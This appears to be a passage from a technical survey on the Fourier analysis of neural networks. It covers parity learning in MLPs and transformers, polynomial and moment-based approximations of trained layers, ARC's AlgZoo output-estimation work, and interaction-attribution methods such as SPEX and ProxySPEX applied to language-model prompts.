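A *sparse* parity multiplies a few of the n inputs, and the learner has to find out which ones. The function has no lower-degree terms to guide training. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (Pavlov, 2026) summarizes a 2022 result by Barak and colleagues that networks can still learn sparse parities. Gradient descent gradually strengthens the right solution, but the error barely changes until it suddenly drops. A network may therefore be forming high-degree structure even while its error curve is flat.

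For parities of many inputs, the gradient is too small to be useful. Suppose there are 101 inputs, the target is a parity of 50 of them, and a neuron gives every input the same weight. By symmetry, all Fourier coefficients of the same degree are equal, and there are about 2 × 10²⁹ of them at each relevant degree. Their squares add up to at most 1, so none can exceed about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Detecting a gradient this small would take around 10²⁹ examples.

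Older arguments showed only that gradient methods cannot learn every parity, because the gradient barely depends on which one is the target. They left open whether training could succeed on one parity chosen in advance. Pavlov writes that Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that gradient descent on one-hidden-layer ReLU networks fails on fixed parities too, using new bounds on how fast Fourier coefficients shrink. The result can't apply to the smallest parities, since a single input is itself a parity and is easy to learn. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network can represent the parity of all its inputs, so the obstacle is in the training.

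### Parity in transformers

Transformers have similar trouble with parity, for a reason specific to their architecture. They move information between positions through *attention*, which takes a weighted average over the input. Flipping one of n inputs usually changes the average by only about 1/n, so the network has to amplify this small difference to reverse the output. *Layer normalization* can do this because it divides a vector of activations by its standard deviation, which makes a small difference large when the standard deviation is nearly zero.

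Hahn and Rofin (2024) showed in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that this makes highly sensitive transformers fragile. A small random change to the weights typically moves the standard deviation away from zero, which removes most of the amplification. They measured this effect by *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights.

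Their theorem gives a lower bound on sharpness in terms of average sensitivity. For any function, average sensitivity equals Σ k · W_k, where W_k is the weight at degree k, so for a function with values ±1 it is the average degree. If the network's width is more than 12 times its number of layers, the sharpness on very long inputs is at least the average degree divided by the input length n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. For parity this ratio is n/n = 1, which is the squared error of always answering 0. For majority it shrinks on the order of 1/√n.

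Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 signs (±1), with ten random starts for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first sign and the average of the signs, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Across 39 successful runs on parities of 25 signs, the loss on average dropped suddenly just as sharpness jumped.

The researchers also trained transformers on part of the truth table of random functions of ten ±1 inputs and used them to fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and new transformers trained on them had lower sharpness. This is consistent with a preference for flat minima, although the theorem describes the loss around a solution and doesn't show which solution training will reach.

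Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, extended the argument from average sensitivity to individual inputs. They proved that for almost every choice of weights, once inputs are long enough, the transformer has many inputs on which no single bit flip changes the output. Flipping any bit changes parity, so the weights that compute parity at every input length have zero volume in the space of all weights.

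The same theorem covers sparse parities and even the degree-1 function that returns the first input. Yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn that degree-1 function reliably at moderate lengths. For a four-layer network of width 256, the theorem guarantees about n²⁷ such inputs on strings of length n. This exceeds the total number of strings until n passes about 200, so the guarantee can't hold at shorter lengths. Zero volume is therefore weak evidence about what networks learn in practice.

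In the most recent tests, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*) trained four-layer transformers on a range of tasks with 8 to 256 inputs. The networks learned majority easily, and some that had trained on at most 32 inputs still computed it correctly on 256. They failed on parity even on their training data. With eight inputs, only 256 different strings of signs exist, yet accuracy on the 65,536 training examples was between 50% and 59%. Some runs learned sparse parity, but at most one in 25 succeeded at each length from 64 upward. Networks in Hahn and Rofin's experiments sometimes learned parities of 25 signs, so the difficulty of parity also depends on the architecture and training procedure.

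### Writing out the steps

Parity becomes much easier when a transformer can write down intermediate results. Let t₁ = x₁ and compute

tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ · xᵢ

for each later input. The last value, tₙ, is the parity of all n signs. As a function of the original inputs it has degree n, but each step multiplies only two signs, so it has degree 2 and average sensitivity 2. The transformer reads the previous result from its own output and does not have to combine all n inputs in one pass.

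Hahn and Rofin proved that the same holds for any *finite automaton*, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. If the transformer writes out the state after each symbol, the average sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the input is. When they trained a transformer to write out the running parity, sharpness remained low even for about 300 inputs. Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this result in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* to explain why written reasoning helps on parity, even though some transformers can represent parity in a single pass. Chen and colleagues describe writing out the steps as adding an intermediate state to each input.

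Large language models show a similar difference with and without reasoning. With reasoning switched off, none of the five pretrained models that Altabaa and colleagues tested could reliably compute the parity of 128 inputs. GPT-5 with reasoning on solved most of the tasks at that length, and parity is not among the exceptions they list.

Each step still has to be very accurate, because a single mistake reverses the final answer. If every step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the result after 100 steps is right only 57% of the time.

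Writing out the steps can also make the expected output easier to estimate. If the signs are independent and xᵢ has mean μᵢ, the mean of tᵢ is μᵢ times the mean of tᵢ₋₁, so an estimator can find the exact mean by tracking one number, without computing any high-degree terms. The shortcut fails if the signs depend on one another. On the even-parity strings, for example, an estimator would also have to track the covariance between the last sign and the product of the earlier ones.

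## Trained networks replaced by polynomials

The proofs for cumulant propagation, which carries approximate cumulants through a network layer by layer, assume random weights. Trained weights don't satisfy that assumption, but for a single layer with Gaussian inputs, we can still calculate the closest linear or quadratic function exactly, whatever the weights are.

### A closed-form stand-in for one layer

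Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive such stand-ins for networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets (biases) and g is the activation function. If the inputs have covariance matrix Σ, ordinary least squares gives the best linear approximation a slope matrix of Cov(f(x), x) · Σ⁻¹. Its constant term makes its mean equal to E[f].

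*Stein's lemma*, an identity for Gaussian variables, reduces the covariance to an average over one neuron at a time. If yᵢ is the input to hidden neuron i, then

Cov(g(yᵢ), xⱼ) = Cov(yᵢ, xⱼ) · E[g′(yᵢ)].

The slope g′ of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that the neuron is active. Substituting this into the least-squares formula cancels Σ and leaves the slope matrix W₂PW₁, where P is the diagonal matrix of these probabilities. The best linear approximation therefore replaces each ReLU with a function that multiplies its input by the neuron's probability of being active and adds a constant.

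The quadratic version adds one more term per neuron. A ReLU with a standard Gaussian input z becomes

0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z².

The best quadratic for the whole network is the sum of its neurons' quadratics, weighted by W₂.

Since the constant term requires E[f], a polynomial replacement is mainly useful when the input distribution changes. The average of a quadratic depends only on the means and covariances of its inputs. If the mean of z moves from 0 to 1, the quadratic predicts an average output of 1.098, and the true value is 1.083. If the mean moves to 3, it predicts 3.69, but the true value is 3.00.

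Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They modeled the images as a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit. The closed formula for the quadratic required too much computation, because 784 pixels give 307,720 quadratic terms, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Instead, they started from the coefficients for standard Gaussian inputs and finished the fit by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. The resulting quadratic explained over 95% of the variance of the network's outputs on the mixture.

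The linear stand-in also captured features that the network used to classify real digits. It has ten outputs, so it responds to only ten directions in the 784-dimensional input space. Removing the four strongest directions from the test images cut the original network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten cut it to roughly chance level, although people could still read the digits.

This result comes from one small network on an easy task, and Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. They consider degree 2 the practical limit for layers with tens of thousands of inputs, because each extra degree multiplies the number of coefficients by the number of inputs. The 95% is an average over typical inputs, so the missing 5% could include every rare output.

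### Layers that are already quadratic

Some layers need no approximation. A *bilinear layer* multiplies pairs of linear functions, (w·x)(v·x), and adds up the products, so each output is a quadratic form xᵀQx for some symmetric matrix Q. Its expected value is the sum of Qᵢⱼ · E[xᵢxⱼ] over all i and j, for any input distribution.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) split Q into its eigenvectors, which turns the output into a weighted sum of squares. In their MNIST networks, a few eigenvectors per digit kept almost all of the accuracy. In a small language model trained on children's stories, they found an output feature that is active on negation words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. It depends mainly on products of negation features with features that favor negative words,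 so it is a degree-2 interaction that one can read from the weights.

Language models with bilinear layers perform almost as well as those with SwiGLU, a type of layer common in large models. In six-layer models trained on the same amount of data, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its SwiGLU layers during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than after the same amount of ordinary training. The converted model performs similarly to the original but computes a different function, so an exact analysis of it would not be exact for the original.

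Stacking layers brings the difficulty back. Two bilinear layers in a row compute a polynomial of degree 4, whose mean depends on fourth-order moments of the input, and ten layers compute one of degree 1,024. Transformers also contain attention and normalization, which are not polynomials.

### Training on means and covariances

One way to handle several trained layers is to approximate the activations as Gaussian after each layer and keep only their means and covariances. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, used this approximation to train image classifiers. If the loss is squared error, its average over images of one class depends only on the mean and variance of the outputs:

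E‖y − t‖² = ‖E[y] − t‖² + total variance of y,

where y is the network's output and t is the target for that class. Fischer and colleagues computed the mean and covariance of the training images in each class, propagated them through the network, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent on the resulting loss. They then tested those weights on real images.

On MNIST, ordinary training reached about 94% accuracy or more, and training on propagated means and covariances was 3.3 percentage points less accurate. Most of this loss came from treating the images as Gaussian. Ordinary training on samples from the same Gaussians was 2.4 points less accurate than training on real digits, so the approximation inside the network accounted for about 0.9 points.

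On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the propagated version reached 37.6% accuracy, against 34.8% for ordinary training. Fischer and colleagues suggest that its statistics were more accurate because they came from all 50,000 training images, while ordinary training used batches of 100. Both accuracies are far below those of convolutional networks, so the networks tested here may have been too weak to use anything beyond means and covariances.

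The researchers also built a task in which the two classes had identical means and covariances. Training on those two statistics alone gave chance-level accuracy. Adding third-order cumulants in the first layer raised accuracy close to the 96% that ordinary training achieved.

These experiments show that the approximation is good enough to find useful weights. This requires less accuracy than estimating a given network's expected output, because a classifier can choose the right label even when its predicted outputs are somewhat off.

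Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, test the propagated distributions directly. A residual layer adds its input to its output, and the two are correlated. If x is standard Gaussian, x + ReLU(x) has variance 2.34, but the separate variances of x and ReLU(x) add up to only 1.34. Kuang and Lin derive formulas for the covariance and for layers with several common activation functions. These formulas are exact as long as each layer's input is Gaussian.

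They compared the method with simpler approximations on 36 kinds of network. When the inputs varied widely, the simpler approximations typically had 33 to 2,000 times the method's error in the output mean and covariance, measured by a standard distance between distributions. Some of the networks had trained weights, but the main comparison pools them with randomly weighted ones, so it doesn't give a separate accuracy for trained residual networks.

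The clearest results on trained models come from networks with one hidden layer fitted to eleven regression datasets, where Kuang and Lin again did better than earlier approximations. But the input was fixed and the weights varied according to a learned distribution, which is the reverse of averaging over inputs with fixed weights. Their formulas also do not cover attention.

### Low-order statistics come first

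Networks tend to rely on simple statistics early in training. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier and then more complex ones.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied which statistics of its training data a network uses. They trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network with residual layers, on real CIFAR-10 images and separately on artificial copies of the dataset. They tested every trained network on real images. For one copy, they sampled each class from a Gaussian with that class's mean and covariance. Training on this copy gave the same test accuracy as training on real images for about the first 50 steps. Two more realistic copies, made with image generators,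 matched the accuracy from real images for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

Refinetti and colleagues could follow the process mathematically in a simpler, single-neuron model. The weights first line up with the difference between the class means, then adjust to the covariances, and only later respond to fourth-order cumulants. The decision boundary stays linear throughout, so a network can use higher-order statistics of the data without computing a higher-degree function of its input.

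In 2024, Belrose and colleagues also reported that networks use low-order statistics first. Belrose and Rigg then used their polynomial stand-ins to test whether the degree of the learned function also rises during training. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the linear stand-in for their MNIST network became much less accurate, while the quadratic one lost little accuracy. This fits with the network learning linear features first and quadratic ones later.

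This ordering is only mildly encouraging for estimating outputs. A Gaussian description of the data accounted for the ResNet's accuracy for only about 50 steps, and we want to predict the outputs of the fully trained network.

### What training does to the cumulants

Estimates for random networks rely on randomly signed weights cancelling one another. Suppose a neuron adds up 256 independent activations, each with a third-order cumulant of 1, using weights of 1/16 or −1/16. If the signs are random, the third-order cumulant of the sum is typically about 1/256. If training makes all the signs agree, it is 1/16, or 16 times larger. If training instead puts a weight of 1 on a single activation and 0 on the rest, the cumulant stays at 1, however wide the layer is.

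Kuang and Lin construct a small network in which this last case makes the Gaussian approximation fail. The first neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the second outputs 1 only if the first exceeds 3, which never happens. Approximating the first neuron's output as a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 gives the second neuron a 2.3% chance of outputting 1.

Training can also remove the low-degree terms. Take two fair signs, x₁ and x₂, and the four neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Each neuron has two thirds of its variance at degree 1. If the next layer weights the first two by 1 and the last two by −1, the linear terms cancel and the sum is exactly 2x₁x₂. An estimator that kept only the linear part of each neuron would predict zero variance for this output.

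Fischer and colleagues give sufficient, but not necessary, conditions for a Gaussian description to remain accurate in wide trained networks. Roughly, the conditions are that individual weights stay of order 1/√n, where n is the width, and that the inputs to different neurons in a layer stay nearly uncorrelated. In small networks trained on a two-input task, the error in the predicted output distribution grew after training but remained modest. These results don't guarantee a small error for an estimator that has to work for every trained network.

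### Hermite coefficients as advice

In 2025, ARC worked on a simple case in which the trained weights could be chosen adversarially. The network has Gaussian inputs, a very wide hidden layer with random weights, and a single output that passes through a final activation function. Only the second-layer weights are trained. The estimator must match sampling for every choice of those weights, on average over the random first layer.

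ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the low-order cumulants may not be the largest. ARC's alternative starts from f, the input to the final activation function. If we knew the cumulants of f, we could use them to estimate the mean output.

To get the cumulants, ARC writes f as a Hermite expansion and collects the coefficients of each degree d into a *tensor*, an array with d indices. For degree 2 this is a matrix A. If f contains only degree-2 terms, its second, third and fourth cumulants are

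2·tr(A²), 8·tr(A³) and 48·tr(A⁴),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When f contains terms of many degrees, each cumulant becomes an infinite sum of similar products, in which tensors of different degrees are multiplied and summed over shared indices.

Suppose training has produced f = 2z₁z₂, with z₁ and z₂ independent standard Gaussians, and the final activation is a ReLU. Then f = zᵀAz, where A has 0s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, so f has variance 4, third cumulant 0 and fourth cumulant 96. The exact expected output is 2/π, or about 0.637. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as f gives 0.798, and including the fourth cumulant improves the estimate to 0.598.

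ARC still has to find the tensors and add up the sum. It supplies the tensors as *advice*, the explanation that the matching sampling principle allows an estimator to receive. The advice can be about as long as the list of second-layer weights. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the tensors up to degree 3 have about a million entries in total, so they fit. ARC shows that the tensors fit whenever the estimator has to match fewer samples than there are hidden neurons. It also believes a second program could learn the tensors during training.

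The second problem was only partly solved. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise it needs a fast way to compute the products and identify those too small to matter. ARC warned that the finished algorithm might be so complicated that it would perform worse than sampling in practice, though it might also beat sampling on typical networks. Even a complete solution would cover only a narrow case, since real training changes every layer. In 2026, Winer judged that ARC did not fully understand any nontrivial problem involving training, which suggests that the gap remained.

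### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* offered a more direct test, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks perform simple tasks on sequences. ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number. They are *recurrent* networks, which read one number at a time and update a list of hidden activations h by the same rule at each step:

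h_new = ReLU(A·h + b·x),

where x is the next number, A is a matrix and b is a vector. After the last number, another matrix converts h into a score for each position. The quantity to estimate is the network's accuracy on standard Gaussian inputs.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | State of ARC's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full understanding, far cheaper than sampling |
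| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial understanding, no competitive estimate |

ARC scores an estimate in two ways. The first compares its squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be accurate by luck, so ARC averages the error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or, better, by retraining from different random starts. The second is *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits the unexplained coincidences an explanation relies on. ARC calls a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

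For the 10-parameter network, the difference between the two scores is linear within each of six wedges of the input plane. In four of them, the correct position always gets the higher score. In the other two, the difference is almost proportional to x₀ − x₁, with coefficients that agree in size to about 1 part in 2,048. The network's decision boundary therefore lies at a tiny angle to the correct one. The region between them covers about 1/(2π · 2,048) of the plane, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach similar precision.

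The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 to check the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 to compare coefficients in four wedges, and about 22 for the two close matches. ARC considers this total a plausible match for the optimization that training performed.

Checking every linear region works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. ARC reduced the work for the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries, and looked for meaningful features in the 432-parameter network instead. One of its 16 hidden neurons approximately stores the largest number seen up to the previous step, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more compute similar quantities, including the maximum with one particular number left out. These help identify the second-largest number, because leaving out a number changes the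 maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest.

ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But the design doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in its design. The descriptions of the first five are also only approximate, and the errors are larger for more complicated neurons.

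Sampling is hard to beat here because running the network takes so little computation. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million and estimate the accuracy to within roughly 0.2 percentage points. The network also has almost none of the properties that helped with random networks. With 16 neurons and ten steps, it would be far too narrow for its depth even if its weights were random. It also uses the same matrix at every step, so the weights in different layers are not independent. ARC expects this reuse to make even random recurrent networks much harder to analyze than the random networks it has studied.

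ARC has made the 432-parameter network a public challenge and would consider it a major breakthrough if a method matched sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks. It expects a solution to be mostly algorithmic and to combine the analysis of features with the systematic checking that worked on the smaller networks. Large language models can easily perform the same tasks, so a method that fails on these networks is unlikely to fully explain a language model.

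## Language models with parts of the prompt removed

Language models are far larger than the AlgZoo networks that ARC has not yet managed to analyze from their weights. We can still measure part of a language model's Fourier expansion by deleting parts of a prompt and recording how the model's score changes. This requires many runs of the model, so it does not replace sampling, but it shows how much of the model's behavior low-degree terms can explain.

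A fixed prompt can be split into n parts, such as words, sentences or retrieved passages. The variable xᵢ is +1 if part i stays and −1 if a blank token replaces it. The *masking function* f(x) is the model's score on the resulting text. For a classifier, the score can be the logit of one class. For a model that writes an answer, researchers usually measure how likely it is to write the same answer it gave to the full prompt.

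Since f is a function of n signs, it has a Fourier expansion. The constant term is the average score when each part is deleted with probability 1/2. The coefficient on xᵢ is half the average change in score from restoring part i, and the higher-degree terms describe interactions between parts.

### Two passages that each suffice

Suppose a prompt contains two passages that both state the answer. The model scores 1 if it sees at least one of them and 0 otherwise. It fails only when both are missing, so

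f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)/4 = 3/4 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 − x₁x₂/4.

The best additive fit drops the last term.

| Passages left in the prompt | True score | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

The additive fit is off by 1/4 in every case, so its squared error is 1/16, one third of the score's variance of 3/16. Its constant term equals the true average score when each passage is deleted with probability one half. But when each passage is kept with probability 0.9, the fit predicts an average score of 1.15, while the true average is 0.99.

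If the model needed both passages, the function would be 1/4 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 + x₁x₂/4. The degree-1 coefficients are the same as before, so a method that scores each passage separately can't distinguish two redundant passages from two that are both necessary, but the sign of the interaction can.

### Recovering a few large coefficients

A prompt with 1,000 parts has about 8 trillion sets of up to five parts, too many for the plain low-degree algorithm, which estimates each set's coefficient separately. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds the large coefficients without listing every set. It assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves few parts.

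SPEX first combines many coefficients into a few sums. It introduces b control signs and sets each part's sign to the product of a random subset of them. Running the model on all 2ᵇ settings of the controls gives a function of only b signs, whose Fourier transform is easy to compute. Products of part signs that reduce to the same product of controls are indistinguishable, so their coefficients add up, which is called *aliasing* in signal processing.

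Take three passages and two controls u and v, with x₁ = u, x₂ = v and x₃ = uv. The four resulting masks are the even-parity strings, on which x₁x₂ always equals x₃. Eight coefficients collapse into four sums:

- c(∅) + c({1,2,3})
- c({1}) + c({2,3})
- c({2}) + c({1,3})
- c({3}) + c({1,2})

If the first two passages each suffice and the third is irrelevant, these sums are 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. The −1/4 could come from the coefficient on x₃ or the one on x₁x₂. To find out which, we reverse x₃ in all four masks and run the model again. Every term that contains x₃ changes sign, but the last sum is still −1/4. If only one of its two coefficients is large, it must be the one on x₁x₂.

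With three passages, this uses all eight possible masks, but with long prompts it needs only some of them. Reversing a group of parts shows whether the unknown set S contains an odd or even number of parts from that group. Reversing one part at a time would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 parts. SPEX instead chooses the groups from a *BCH code*, an error-correcting code that can locate up to t flipped bits in an n-bit message from about t·log₂(n) such parity checks. The parts in S correspond to the flipped bits.

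Kang and colleagues set t to 5. If noise gives some of the parity checks the wrong sign, these errors count toward the same limit, so the basic decoder is guaranteed to identify a set of two parts with up to three wrong signs, but a set of five only if every sign is correct. SPEX also uses a decoder that takes into account how reliable each sign looks and can sometimes exceed this limit.

Some sums contain two or more large coefficients, which interferes with decoding. SPEX therefore runs the procedure three times, each with an independent assignment of parts to controls. Whenever it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient's contribution from all three sets of sums. This can leave a single large coefficient in a sum that previously had two, so SPEX repeats the decoding until it finds no new coefficients.

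With b = 8, the three assignments give 768 masks. For a prompt of 467 to 973 parts, SPEX runs the model on each mask and on 50 reversed versions of it, for a total of 39,168 calls. Using 39,168 random masks instead would estimate the average score at a deletion rate of one half to within about 0.5% of the score's standard deviation. The extra structure in SPEX's masks is useful for predicting the score on particular masks, or its average at other deletion rates.

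### Accuracy and degree

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A small DistilBERT model classified movie reviews. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions, which require operations such as counting and sorting. The parts removed were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two tasks.

*Faithfulness* is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the variance, computed on 10,000 new random masks per prompt. The linear methods in the table are LIME and the Banzhaf value. The best competing interaction method in each case was *Faith-Banzhaf*, which fits all terms up to a chosen degree.

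| Task and number of parts | Model calls per prompt | SPEX | Best linear method | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 21,504 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
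| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

SPEX beat the linear methods throughout. On prompts short enough to list every pair or triple of their parts, it did only about as well as Faith-Banzhaf, so its main advantage is that it still works on long prompts.

Shapley-type methods did much worse on faithfulness. SHAP, a popular linear method, had a faithfulness of −17 on the longest reviews. It gives most weight to masks that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing, and its attributions are designed to add up to the score on the full prompt, so a test on half-deleted prompts puts it at a disadvantage.

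The results also give a rough Fourier spectrum, because the faithfulness of the best degree-d fit is the share of the variance at degrees 1 to d. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, fits of degree 1, 2 and 3 reached faithfulness of 0.75, 0.93 and 0.98, so about 75% of the variance is at degree 1, 18% at degree 2 and 5% at degree 3. This is similar to the spectrum of a single ReLU. On HotpotQA, the model's output depends much more on interactions between sentences. With 8 to 15 sentences, the shares at degrees 1 to 4 were about 38%, 25%, 14% and 7%.

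SPEX typically kept between 36 and 150 coefficients for prompts of more than 32 parts. Most of the interactions it recovered involved fewer than five parts, but the decoder's limit also makes larger sets hard to find. In one HotpotQA prompt with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

In an altered version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered it wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful fourth-order interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all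 four words with synonyms cut the failure rate to near zero. This is better evidence for the interaction than faithfulness alone, because the edited prompts were ordinary text with nothing deleted.

### Reading the coefficients off decision trees

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per prompt takes a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of calls by about a factor of ten by using another regularity, which is that when a set of parts has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. In movie reviews and image captions, they took each of the strongest interactions and removed one part at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting subsets were also among the strongest. Staircase functions, which neural networks learn easily, have a similar structure.

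Decision trees learn such functions well. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits *gradient-boosted trees* to the scores, adding small trees one at a time, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. The trees take little compute to evaluate, and their Fourier coefficients can be computed exactly.

The calculation starts at the leaves, which are constants. Where a tree splits on part i, let f₊ be the function on the branch where the part stays and f₋ the function on the other branch. The function at the split is

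(f₊ + f₋)/2 + xᵢ · (f₊ − f₋)/2.

For the two passages, a tree can first check passage 1. If it is present, the score is 1. If not, the tree checks passage 2, which gives 1/2 + x₂/2. Combining the two branches with the formula gives

(3/4 + x₂/4) + x₁(1/4 − x₂/4),

which is the expansion we found before. A tree that makes at most d checks on any path has degree at most d, so the allowed depth of the trees limits the degree that each can contribute.

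ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set's faithfulness. ProxySPEX can then refit the kept coefficients to the original scores if that improves accuracy on held-out masks.

Butler and colleagues used between 2n·log₂(n) and 8n·log₂(n) masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for a prompt with 100 parts. They tested reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and images with captions. The paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the two question-answering tasks, but its appendix lists one with 3 billion. ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful on average than LASSO, a linear fit that sets many coefficients to zero. With so few masks, SPEX rarely did better than LASSO.

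The trees can fail when a term has a large coefficient but none of its smaller subsets do. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random degree-5 terms, with no lower-degree terms, and the trees fitted it poorly. A parity of five parts would cause the same difficulty, because the first four splits don't improve the fit of a tree that chooses one split at a time.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) also fits trees, but computes the interaction scores directly from them rather than from Fourier coefficients. It then corrects for the difference between the trees and the real model.

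Modeling interactions is not always worth the extra evaluations. ProxySPEX can also switch off a model's attention heads at random instead of removing parts of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the early layers' heads contributed almost independently to accuracy on history questions, while interactions within a layer mattered more in later layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used a purely linear method to find the heads most important for math. With 300 evaluations, this method did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500. ProxySPEX was designed for about 5,000 evaluations, so the comparison doesn't show how it performs with that many.

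### Searching by total weight

The algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 also finds large coefficients. It goes through the inputs one at a time and divides the possible sets into those that contain the input and those that don't. It estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group, discards groups whose sum is below a threshold, and keeps dividing the rest. If f is between −1 and 1, at most 100 groups at each stage can have a sum above 0.01, however many sets they contain.

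We can estimate the group weights without knowing the individual coefficients. Let S be the members we have chosen from the first j positions. We draw pairs of random inputs that agree on every position after j and are independent on the first j positions. For each pair, we multiply the two outputs by each other and by the value of x_S at each input, then average over many pairs. This average estimates the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets whose members among the first j positions are exactly S. In the two-passage example, the group of sets that contain passage 1 has weight 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

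*Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applied this search to a neural network that encodes messages, using between 10 and 800 queries per estimate. The estimates converged fastest for a part of the network that computes a parity. Parity is easy for this search to find because it has a single large coefficient, even though it is hard for gradient descent to learn.

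Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, adapt the search to the neurons inside a network. They record whether each neuron in a layer is on or off and look for sets of neurons that jointly affect the output. They count only on–off patterns that occur on real data and treat the function as 0 on all others, because random patterns would be unlike those the network normally produces.

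This restriction causes unplanned aliasing. In an example from Reing and colleagues, only four of the 32 possible patterns of five neurons occur, and in those four the third neuron always equals both the fourth neuron and the product of the first two. The output depends only on the third neuron, yet many larger sets of neurons have equally large coefficients. Reing and colleagues therefore add a check that rejects neurons whose signs can be predicted from the signs of neurons already in the set.

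In a RoBERTa emotion classifier, the search returned sets of up to four neurons in layer 10. Changing these neurons altered the model's decision on 32.4% of 6,400 sentences. But changing a whole set gave a different result from changing its neurons individually in only 0.96% of cases, so this is weak evidence that the interactions matter.

### Random deletion as smoothing

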